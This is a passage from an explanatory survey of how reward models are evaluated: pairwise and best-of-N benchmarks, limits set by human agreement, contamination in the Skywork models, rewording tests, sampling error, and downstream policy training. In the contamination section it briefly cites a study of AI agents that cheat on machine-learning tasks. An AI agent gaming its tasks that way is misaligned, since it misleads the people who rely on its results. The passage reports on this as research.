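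The preference labels in RMB come from GPT-4. Three people who judged a sample of 200 pairs agreed with 75.4% of the helpfulness labels and 78.0% of the harmlessness labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with 83.8% of the helpfulness labels, which may be because it made fewer mistakes than the annotators or because it shares some of GPT-4's preferences. Either way, a higher RMB score doesn't necessarily mean closer agreement with people.

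The human-preference half of Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), avoids this problem by using 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena directly. The votes compare 20 well-known language models on prompts in more than 121 languages, though over half the prompts are in English. The accuracy score excludes votes for a tie. PPE also ranks the 20 language models using each reward model's judgments and correlates this ranking with the one from the votes. A reward model may disagree with many individual voters and still rank the language models correctly, because errors in individual votes tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons.

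### Thirty-two responses to one prompt

The other half of PPE imitates training, in which a reward model scores many responses from one policy, including naturally occurring mistakes. Frick and colleagues took prompts from five benchmarks with automatic checkers, covering general knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction following. Four language models each wrote 32 responses to up to 500 prompts per benchmark. Frick and colleagues usually dropped prompts for which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct, partly because the few correct answers to a very hard question may be lucky guesses. They then sampled 2,555 prompts from the rest, with 81,760 responses.

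One way to score a reward model on this data is to draw $K$ of the 32 responses at random, let the reward model pick its favourite, and check whether the pick is correct. With $g(s)=1$ for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, the expected result is

$$B(K)=\mathbb{E}_{S_K}\Big[g\big(\arg\max_{s\in S_K} r(s)\big)\Big],$$

where $S_K$ is the random draw. Plotting $B(K)$ for $K$ from 1 to 32 gives a best-of-K curve.

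Suppose 16 of the 32 responses are correct. A reward model ranks one incorrect response first and otherwise ranks every correct response above every incorrect one. It ranks the correct response higher in 240 of the 256 possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect response, an accuracy of about 94%. The curve showing how often its top pick from $K$ responses is correct starts at 50% for $K=1$ and rises to 84% for $K=4$, then falls to 75% for $K=8$, 50% for $K=16$ and 0% for $K=32$, because larger draws are more likely to include the overrated response. Frick and colleagues summarise each curve by its highest point (84% here), its end point (0% here), and the average squared gap between the reward model's pick and the best response in the draw. The highest point alone would not show that accuracy falls at larger $K$.

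The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve measures how well a reward model's scores separate correct responses from incorrect ones. Suppose the tester accepts every response that scores above some threshold. The ROC curve plots the share of correct responses accepted against the share of incorrect responses accepted, both of which rise as the threshold is lowered. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly drawn correct response outscores a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

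Reward scores have no fixed zero, so pooling responses from different prompts can be misleading. Suppose the correct and incorrect responses score 12 and 11 on one prompt, and 3 and 2 on another. The reward model ranks both pairs correctly, but the area under the ROC curve is only 0.75 because the correct response that scores 3 ranks below the incorrect one that scores 11. Frick and colleagues therefore first rescale the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1, which raises the area to 1 in this example. However, one extremely low score can push the rescaled scores of all the other responses to that prompt close to 1.

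They also compute ordinary pairwise accuracy on five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect response. Generative judges need this version because comparing 32 long responses at once is impractical.

### One right answer among four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) returned to a fixed test but made it harder. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unpublished questions from real users. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, so a random choice would be right 25% of the time. Each domain has its own method for establishing which responses are correct.

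| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response correct |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | two language models agree that it is accurate |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | a program confirms that it obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Maths | 183 | it matches the majority answer of several models, and a person has checked it |
| Safety | 450 | it complies or refuses as a written rubric requires, and a person has checked it |
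| Focus | 495 | it answers the original question and not a slightly altered one |
| Ties | 102 | it is one of several equally valid answers |

For precise instruction following, all four responses to a prompt come from the same language model. Otherwise the test might compare a poor answer that obeys the constraint with an excellent one that doesn't, and it isn't obvious which is better. In Focus, the researchers checked the method used to produce off-topic responses but not every response.

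Unlike the other domains, Ties includes prompts such as one asking for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers. A good reward model should score all seven above every wrong answer without strongly preferring red to green. The Ties score is a weighted combination of two checks. The first is whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and the second is whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

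Suppose red scores 5.0, green 4.6, blue 4.5 and brown 4.2. The reward model passes the first check but fails the second, because the gap between blue and brown (0.3) is smaller than the gap between red and blue (0.5). In training, it would push the policy towards "red" more strongly than away from "brown". If brown scored 3.5, the reward model would pass both checks.

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores. Ties has fewer prompts than Focus, so each of its prompts counts nearly five times as much. Two reward models with the same overall score may be good at quite different things.

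### From two responses to four

A reward model can look much worse on a best-of-4 test than on a pairwise one without making any new mistakes. To succeed, the correct response must beat all three rivals. If it beats each with a probability of 80%, and the three comparisons are independent, it beats all three with a probability of

$$0.8^3=0.512.$$

A reward model that is 80% accurate on pairs can be only about 51% accurate on groups of four. To reach 80% on groups of four, it would need to be about 93% accurate on pairs.

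The three comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same score for the correct response. If that score is too low, the correct response may lose to several of the other responses at once. Random scores put the correct response first 25% of the time, since each of the four responses is equally likely to come first. If the comparisons were independent, each with a 50% chance of success, the figure would be 12.5%.

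A reward model with 80% pairwise accuracy on 100 prompts, with three comparisons each, gets 60 of the 300 comparisons wrong. If each error falls on a different prompt, 60 prompts fail and best-of-4 accuracy is 40%. If the errors fall three to a prompt, only 20 prompts fail and best-of-4 accuracy is 80%. Pairwise accuracy alone doesn't determine where in this range best-of-4 accuracy will be.

| Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-4 if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
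|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0% | 50% |
| 70% | 34.3% | 10% | 70% |
| 80% | 51.2% | 40% | 80% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 70% | 90% |
| 95% | 85.7% | 85% | 95% |

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, measured pairwise and best-of-four accuracy on the same responses. They had language models write four responses to each prompt in different styles, then write a more specific prompt for each response that made it the best of the four. The reward model with the highest pairwise accuracy, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, was right in 69.97% of pairs and 49.16% of groups of four. It would have been right in only about 34% of groups if its errors in the three comparisons within each group were independent, so its mistakes often fell in the same groups.

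Changing the format can also reverse the order of two models. On RMB's harmlessness pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76.4% and Mistral Large 72.5%, but on lists built from the same kind of data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 51.8% and Mistral Large 58.3%. Averaged over all models, RMB scores were 17.5% lower on lists than on pairs. Zhou and colleagues consider the lists the better test because they produce larger differences between models' scores and more closely resemble best-of-N sampling.

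### Fitting generative judges to the tests

A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so the same scores can be used to compare pairs, groups of four or groups of 32. With a generative judge, the evaluator has to decide what to ask and how to turn the reply into a result.

In a pairwise test, the judge usually sees both responses and picks the better one. Judges often favour a response because of its position, so JudgeBench has them judge every pair in both orders. The judge gets credit if it picks the correct response both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts count as wrong.

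This rule changes the chance baseline. A judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time, and one that always picked the first response would score zero. A scalar reward model with random scores would get 50%, because the order doesn't affect it. GPT-4o's 50.9% with a simple prompt is therefore well above chance, although *JudgeBench* describes it as no better than random guessing. The different baselines also mean that the scores of judges and scalar reward models are not quite on the same scale.

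A generative judge's leaderboard score also depends on the prompt it is given. When GPT-4o had to write its own answer before comparing the responses, its JudgeBench score rose to 56.6%. Frick and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 with two judging prompts on their correctness pairs. It averaged 68% with one and 59% with the other, and on maths it scored 86% and 63%.

With four responses, the judge can either pick the best or rate each one separately. Malik and colleagues tried both methods for every judge and reported the better result. Ratings ran from 1 to 10, and judges often gave several responses the same rating. When the correct response tied for first, the judge earned one point divided by the number of tied responses, so a judge that rated every response 7 would score 25%, the same as guessing.

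Other benchmarks give no credit for ties. Zhou and Li used the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge in several ways. Its pairwise accuracy was 66.8% when they used the probabilities it gave to particular words, 58.2% when it ranked all the responses together, and 43.8% when it rated each response separately. The last result is below chance, probably because their formula counts equal ratings as mistakes.

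Safety tests are also hard to interpret because a language model used as a judge may refuse to choose between responses. Zhou and colleagues saw some models give neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their safety policies, and Malik and colleagues warn that providers' filters may have blocked some requests. A low score can therefore reflect refusals more than poor judgement.

### When people disagree

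If the labels are individual human votes, even a perfect reward model can't reach 100% accuracy. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling at 60% to 70% for two older test sets, Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers and OpenAI's data on summaries.

The ceiling on accuracy can be higher than the rate at which people agree with each other. Suppose that in every comparison 75% of people prefer the same response, and each label is one person's vote. A reward model that always picks the majority's choice will match the label 75% of the time, and no model can do better. Two people chosen at random will agree only $0.75^2+0.25^2=62.5\%$ of the time.

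Now suppose instead that everyone agrees on a quarter of the comparisons and people split evenly on the rest. Two random people again agree 62.5% of the time, but the best possible accuracy is now only 62.5%. In general, if the agreement rate is $a$, the ceiling lies between

$$a \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) reports an agreement rate of about 63% on Anthropic's data, which puts the ceiling on accuracy between 63% and 75%. Narrowing that range would require several votes on each comparison, and most preference datasets have only one.

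Wang and colleagues examined two datasets with repeated judgements. In HelpSteer2, where people rate responses from 0 to 4, annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points for 43.5% of responses. In MultiPref, annotators preferred opposite responses overall in 45.6% of pairs, but they all agreed on harmlessness in 87.1%. The accuracy ceiling therefore depends on both the question and the annotators, and a reward model with 70% accuracy might be close to the ceiling on one topic and far below it on another.

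Tests of verifiable correctness have no such ceiling, though an error in the answer key would still cost a perfect reward model a point.

### Leading scores

On 30 September 2026, Wang and colleagues published a comparison of reward models on RM-Bench, RMB, JudgeBench, PPE and RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar reward model from 2025, had the highest average score.

| Test | Chance for a scalar reward model | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
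|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 50% | 82.6% |
| RMB, pairs | 50% | 81.2% |
| RewardBench 2 | 25% in five of six domains | 78.2% |
| PPE, correctness | 50% | 75.1% |
| JudgeBench | 50% | 73.4% |
| PPE, human votes | 50% | 70.6% |

Wang and colleagues took many of the baseline results from the Skywork developers' 2025 report, and the closed models they compared, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. The figures show what a good open reward model can do, but not which system is best now. For example, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini had reached 80.9% on JudgeBench by early 2025.

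Malik and colleagues list a higher RewardBench 2 score, 84.1%, for a version of the same reward model built on Llama 3.1. This version scored 98.4% on Focus but only 66.3% on precise instruction following. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, had a lower overall score of 79.5% but scored 89.8% on maths, compared with the reward model's 77.6%.

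## How far can a benchmark score be trusted?

A benchmark score is meant to show how well a reward model will judge responses outside the benchmark, but it can rise while that ability stays the same. One cause is contamination, where information about the test influences training. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that cheat on machine-learning tasks, describes three ways this happens. Training and test examples may share a source. Test examples may be near-copies of training examples, reworded enough that a search for matching text misses them. Developers may also run many versions of a model on the same test and keep the ones that do well, which requires no leaked data.

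Training on benchmark data can raise scores substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a language model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after training on 15,000 clean examples. Because it answers questions rather than judging responses, the result is only a rough guide for reward models.

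### The Skywork reward models

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) describes two reward models that Skywork AI trained on about 80,000 public preference pairs. The larger one ranked first on RewardBench with a score of 93.8%. The RewardBench team then told the developers that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. These prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated by the language model Llama 3.1 405B. The team suspected that the benchmark's prompts were in Llama's own training data. If so, test prompts reached the reward models without anyone deliberately copying them.

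A script that looks for runs of 7 to 13 words shared with RewardBench prompts flagged 5,402 prompts in Skywork's original training data. The Skywork team removed the flagged pairs from Magpie Ultra and released a corrected dataset, in which the script flagged 445 prompts. The original data matched 673 RewardBench prompts, and the corrected version matched 460. Preference 700K, a dataset used to train several other leading reward models, matched 800.

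The scores rose slightly when the team retrained on the corrected data, from 92.5% to 93.1% for the smaller model and from 93.8% to 94.3% for the larger. Contamination would normally have made the original scores higher. But the script matched prompts, and a reward model that has seen a question with two other answers hasn't necessarily learned which answer the benchmark prefers. Changes this small could also be due to chance. The overlap seems to have had little effect on these two scores, though the result doesn't rule out an effect from leaks that the script couldn't detect. The team had reached 96.8% by filtering the data further, but wrote that it was unclear whether such high scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

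In July 2025 the company released a second series. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a pool of 40 million preference pairs, from which people and language models selected 26 million. The flagship, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, was also trained on some of the discarded pairs with their labels reversed. It had the highest score of any open reward model on all seven benchmarks the team used. On RM-Bench it scored 96.0%, while the best earlier model in the team's comparison scored 83.9%.

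### Removing an answer-format instruction

Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, found these results implausibly good. The flagship, a scalar reward model that writes no reasoning, scored 82% on JudgeBench by Wang's own measurement. That is slightly above the 80.9% of o3-mini, which writes thousands of words of reasoning before each verdict. The team had not released its training data, so Wang looked for an indirect test.

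JudgeBench's 154 knowledge items come from a multiple-choice benchmark. Each prompt ends with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times, such as "KKKKK", so that a program can easily extract it. Wang deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses. The responses still contained their answers elsewhere, so a reward model that judged them on their content should have scored about the same.

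| Reward model | Original items | Instruction removed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M (flagship) | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| 2024 original, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| 2024 corrected, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

The flagship's score fell more than twice as much as that of any of its sister models. It had led its closest sister model, which was trained without the relabelled pairs, by 5.8 points, but afterwards it trailed by 3.2. This suggests that the flagship had adapted to the format of these items, which could happen if the items or close copies of them were in its training data.

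The test doesn't prove contamination, which Wang calls possible but not definite. Training on other questions with the same instruction could have a similar effect. The sister models also lost about 5 points, including one whose training data came out in September 2024, before JudgeBench was published that October. Part of the drop therefore probably has another cause.

The numbers are also small. The flagship got 21 fewer items right and its closest sister model got 7 fewer, and their drops differ by 9 points. If no item changed from wrong to right in either model, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 6 points, assuming the two models' changes are independent. If 14 or more items changed from wrong to right, the margin would exceed the difference. Wang gives only the totals, so the number of such items is unknown.

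The Skywork team doesn't appear to have replied to Wang directly, but a later version of *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a stricter check for contamination. The team had originally removed any training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. For the later version, it searched prompts and responses for shared runs of 5 to 13 words, had a language model examine the matches, and reported no real contamination among them. A search for shared wording can still miss a thorough paraphrase.

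The later version also evaluates policies trained with the reward models, a test Wang had found missing. A policy trained with the V2 Llama 3.1 8B model averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 for one trained with the larger 2024 model. On a private set of human preferences, the V2 model matched people's choices 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. These results are good evidence that the V2 series improved on its predecessors. But both tests used a related model rather than the flagship, so Wang's question remains unanswered.

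### Rewording the test

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of change to RewardBench, each intended to preserve which response was better. Some use fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks around the text. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typos or a paraphrase by a language model. The rest target particular subjects, for example by renaming the variables in a program. They tested seven scalar and three generative reward models, all among the leaders on RewardBench, and scores dropped substantially across models and changes.

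In RewardBench's maths problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading. A reward model can therefore get a perfect score by rating boxed answers higher. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%.

They also trained two reward models, one in the standard way and one with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently.

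| RewardBench section | Standard: original | Standard: changed | With penalty: original | With penalty: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The standard model scores higher than the model with the penalty in every section of the original RewardBench, but the model with the penalty does better on the changed inputs in every section except Safety. When Wu and colleagues used the two models for alignment, the model with the penalty led to better outputs in up to 59% of comparisons, so a developer who chose by RewardBench score would have picked the model that led to worse outputs.

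The drop in accuracy overstates how much the original score was inflated. Some of the changes are designed to mislead the model, such as adding the comment "bad" after every line of the correct program, and few users would write like that. Paraphrasing is a fairer test, and it lowered the standard model's accuracy by between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the section. Even the paraphrasing result may overstate the inflation, because a paraphrase can blur the difference between two responses. Brittleness doesn't imply contamination either, since a reward model can depend on surface features without having seen the test.

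Zhou and Li designed RMGAP to test whether rewording a prompt changes how a reward model ranks the responses. Each style-specific prompt has two paraphrases, and a reward model is consistent if it ranks the four responses identically for all three wordings. The results for six models show that a more accurate model is not always more consistent.

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-4 accuracy | Consistency |
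|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, using word probabilities | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, rating each response | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rating each response | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

Skywork's reward model and Qwen3-235B are almost equally accurate, but Skywork's model is far more stable. Some of the difference comes from the procedure, because Zhou and Li shuffled the four responses before each ranking. A judge that is sensitive to the order of responses would therefore look inconsistent even if the prompt's wording had no effect. The measure is also strict, because swapping the third and fourth responses counts as a failure.

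A reward model can be highly consistent without being accurate. A model that ignored the prompt would rank the responses the same way every time, so it would be 100% consistent. But each of the four responses is the right choice for one of the prompts, so the model's best-of-4 accuracy would be 25%, the same as guessing.

RMGAP is also useful for the Skywork case because it appeared after the V2 models. On the seven older benchmarks, the V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85.8% and the one built on Qwen3 8B averaged 79.3%, although both were trained on the same 26 million pairs. Wang suspected that the Llama base model had been trained on benchmark material. On RMGAP, the Qwen version scored higher, with a pairwise accuracy of 70.0% compared with 68.0% for the Llama version. This fits Wang's suspicion, but RMGAP tests whether a response suits a requested style, and Qwen may be better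 at that. Both V2 models beat Skywork's 2024 model, which scored 64.7%, so the V2 series did improve on material the models weren't trained on.

### Testing where reward models disagree

A test reveals little about which of two reward models is better if they agree on nearly every comparison in it. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for the comparisons on which models disagree most. They took 1,000 prompts from six benchmarks, had a language model rewrite them to reduce contamination, and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. They then scored all the responses with ten reward models and rescaled each one's scores to run from 0 to 1.

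For reward models $A$ and $B$ with rescaled scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the disagreement over responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ is

$$\Big|\big[s_A(y_1)-s_A(y_2)\big]-\big[s_B(y_1)-s_B(y_2)\big]\Big|.$$

Luo and colleagues ranked reward models using the responses which the models disagreed about most. For a prompt asking what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff, Skywork's V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored the shorter answer 0.907 and the longer one 0.319, while another reward model, ArmoRM, scored them 0.596 and 0.745. The disagreement is the difference between the two models' score gaps, $|0.588-(-0.149)|=0.737$. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, Luo and colleagues picked the ten largest disagreements and asked Claude Sonnet 4, which they call the oracle, which response was better. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the wins to produce the ranking.

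The ranking differs greatly from the RewardBench 2 ranking. The table lists the eight reward models for which the Skywork team also reports a RewardBench 2 score.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Agreement with the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8% | 91.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7% | 74.8% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9% | 49.9% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 66.5% | 48.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 44.1% |
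| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 37.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7% | 26.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 24.9% |

The reward model with the best RewardBench 2 score in the table comes last. When it strongly disagrees with another model, the oracle agrees with it only 24.9% of the time. This doesn't mean that it is usually wrong, because the oracle can agree with only one model in each disagreement, so the average across all ten models is about 50% however good they are. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, since the ranking stayed much the same in five runs with different prompts and responses.

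The result therefore depends on the oracle. Luo and colleagues had three language-processing researchers judge 200 of the comparisons. Claude agreed with their majority vote 94.5% of the time, GLM-4-Plus 93.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.5%. These rates are very high for preferences between open-ended answers. In the human check of RMB, people agreed with only about three quarters of GPT-4's labels. Extreme disagreements may be easier to judge because one response is clearly bad, and a majority vote removes some individual quirks.

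The published examples are less reassuring. In one, both answers about the lemming correctly say that mass suicide is a myth, and the oracle preferred the more detailed answer. In another, it had to choose between two competent poems. Luo and colleagues criticise a reward model for preferring a shorter answer in three of the five examples, and the criticised model is from the Skywork V2 series in all five. These models may generalise badly, or their training may have given them a stronger preference for brevity than Claude and three researchers have. The high agreement between Claude and the researchers can't settle this, because they may all prefer fuller answers.

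### Sampling error

Even a clean test with perfect labels gives only an estimate, because it contains a limited number of prompts. If a reward model has accuracy $p$ on $n$ independently chosen prompts, the 95% margin is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Several leading reward models score about 40% on RewardBench 2's 160 prompts for precise instruction following. The margin is then

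$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times 0.6}{160}}\approx 0.076,$$

or 7.6 percentage points, so the accuracy on all prompts of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 48%. Halving the margin would take four times as many prompts. Skywork's larger 2024 model scored 40.3% before the correction of its training data and 37.5% after, a difference of about four prompts, which is no evidence of a change. The 66.2% of the V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B is well outside the margin.

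Averaging the six domains reduces the margin of error on the overall score to about 2.2 points for a typical leading model. Seven of the twelve rival models in the Skywork team's comparison scored between 75.3% and 76.7%, so their order could easily change with a new set of prompts.

Two reward models can be compared more precisely when they are scored on the same prompts, because prompts that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap between their scores. Suppose one gets 72 of 160 prompts right and the other 64, a gap of 5 points. If they differ on only 12 prompts, and the first is right on 10 of those, the margin of error on the gap is 4.2 points and the first is probably better. If they differ on 60, and the first is right on 34, the margin is 9.5 points and the gap could be luck. This calculation needs results for individual prompts, which are public for 188 models on the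 benchmark by Malik and colleagues.

When a developer tests many versions of a reward model and picks the best, sampling error biases the winner's score upward. If ten reward models all have a true accuracy of 40% and are tested on 160 prompts, the best will score about 46% on average, assuming their errors are independent. Real versions of one model share many errors, so the gain would be smaller, but the winner's score would still tend to be too high.

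### Remedies and their costs

New prompts, like most of those in RewardBench 2, are the most direct defence against contamination, but the protection weakens once the benchmark is public. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that reWordBench's altered items may eventually enter training data like the originals. Benchmark makers can add a canary string, distinctive text that lets developers filter the files out, but this only works if developers look for it and nobody has copied the items without it.

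Another option is to keep generating new tests, as the maximum-discrepancy competition does. Luo and colleagues needed 450 judgements, whereas labelling every pair of responses would have taken 10,000. But a fully labelled set can score any number of reward models, while the competition requires ten judgements for each new pair of models, so comparing 46 reward models would take 10,350, more than labelling the full set.

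Wang suggests keeping some benchmark data closed. This would prevent developers from training on the items, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking them. Wang could find the five-letter instruction, and Wu and colleagues could find the boxed answers, only because those benchmarks were open. Developers can also learn about a closed test from their scores if they may submit as many versions as they like.

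Contamination is much easier to find when training data is disclosed. The RewardBench team discovered the overlap in 2024 because Skywork's dataset was public, whereas in 2025 Wang had to infer what the flagship might have been trained on. Companies may have business reasons to keep their data private, and a leaderboard that flags contamination only in data it can inspect gives them another reason. Wang therefore proposes that leaderboards label every reward model as open-source, open-weight or closed. The label is very easy to add, and readers can use it to see how far they can check a score, but not whether the score is inflated.

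Wang's last suggestion is to train a common policy with each reward model instead of relying on fixed comparisons. This would be harder to game, but every leaderboard entry would require a training run.

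## How is the quality of the resulting policy measured?

Downstream evaluation judges a reward model by the responses it helps produce. Researchers use its scores to select responses or train a policy, then grade the resulting responses by some other means. This can reveal differences that a fixed test misses, since Wen and colleagues found that reward models of similar accuracy can lead to policies of different quality. But the grade also depends on choices unrelated to the reward model.

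### Selecting with best-of-N

The design that needs the least compute involves no training. Researchers apply best-of-N sampling to a fixed policy and grade the responses that the reward model selects, for example against an answer key. They can reuse the same samples for every reward model, so evaluating another one only requires scoring them. That can still be a lot of work. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, drew 1,024 responses to each of 500 maths problems, so every reward model had to score over 500,000 responses.

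A larger N means stronger selection, which researchers usually express as the KL divergence from the starting policy. Suppose no two responses have the same score, and let $u$ be the share of the policy's responses that score below a given response. Best-of-N multiplies that response's probability by $Nu^{N-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

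The divergence is about 1.8 nats for N = 16 and about 4.5 nats for N = 256 (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). Even a reward model that ranked responses at random would move the policy as far. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula gives the maximum divergence. If a policy writes only two different responses, each half the time, best-of-2 returns the higher-scoring one 75% of the time. The divergence is then 0.13 nats, while the formula gives 0.19.

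One set of N responses is enough to estimate the result for every smaller number $n$. Sort the responses from the lowest reward model score to the highest, and let $g_i$ be the grade of the $i$-th. This response wins a random draw of $n$ if it is in the draw and the other $n-1$ all come from the $i-1$ below it. The expected grade of the winner is therefore

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,g_i.$$

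Suppose four responses, ordered from lowest to highest reward model score, have grades 1, 3, 5 and 2. If the highest-scoring response drawn is kept, its expected grade is 2.75 for one draw, 3.17 for two, 2.75 for three and 2 for all four. Calculating the expected grade with a formula gives a smoother curve than estimating it from repeated random draws from the same responses.

The starting policy and the prompts limit what selection can achieve. If every response to a prompt is wrong, even a perfect reward model can't pick a right one. The number of responses, N, also matters, as the earlier example with ten responses showed.

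### Training with reinforcement learning

Best-of-N can only choose among responses sampled from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so the trained policy can produce responses that the starting policy would almost never produce. *APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes PPO and GRPO as the mainstream algorithms. To compare reward models, researchers train the same starting policy separately on each model's scores, then grade the trained policies on prompts not used in training.

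Every reward model needs its own training run, because the policy's responses change as it learns. Wang and colleagues trained with RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt. Each run had 600 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, or 307,200 responses in total. They repeated each main combination of policy and reward model three times with different random seeds. Kim and colleagues had 14 reward models but could use only ten of them for PPO with one policy and nine with another.

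The results of these runs show how much the other choices matter:

- **Starting policy.** Wang and colleagues trained two policies, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, with a reward model built on Qwen. By the end, 41% of the Qwen policy's gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward, compared with 61% for the Llama policy. They attribute the difference to the weaker Llama policy.
- **Checkpoint.** In one of the Qwen runs this share was 7% at step 50 and 39% at step 600. A researcher who stopped early would have thought the reward model nearly faultless.
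- **KL penalty.** With a very weak penalty ($\beta=0.001$), gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak. With $\beta$ at 0.01 or 0.05, it fell by at most 0.007.

The scale of a reward model's scores affects how far the policy moves from its starting point at a fixed $\beta$, so rescaling the scores or comparing policies at equal KL divergence can make the comparison fairer.

### Training with DPO and collecting votes

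Frick and colleagues used people as the final judges. They used 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from Chatbot Arena users and the rest from general knowledge and maths benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 responses to each prompt at varying temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is). Nine reward models then scored the same 128,000 responses.

For each prompt, the response that a reward model scored highest became the chosen response. The rejected response was the one at a randomly drawn rank, such as seventh best, and the researchers used the same ranks for all nine reward models. They then used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each reward model's 8,000 pairs, and put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena with three unmodified Llama models. Users cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

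| Policy | Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with Athene-RM-70B (highest of the nine) | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| Starting policy, no further training | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Trained with InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (lowest) | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

The largest reward model produced the lowest-scoring policy, and the 7B InternLM2 model produced a better policy than the 20B version. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting policy, though the differences are within the margin of error. On Chatbot Arena's scale, the 44-point gap between the best and worst policies means that users would prefer the best one about 56% of the time. Detecting gaps this small takes thousands of votes, and Frick and colleagues limited the experiment to nine reward models because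 of the cost.

Most of the prompts came from the same website as the votes, so the experiment measures how well the policies suit that website's users. The policies were trained with DPO on responses written before training began, so they could not discover new kinds of response that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues caution that PPO might require different properties in a reward model.

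### A large reward model in place of people

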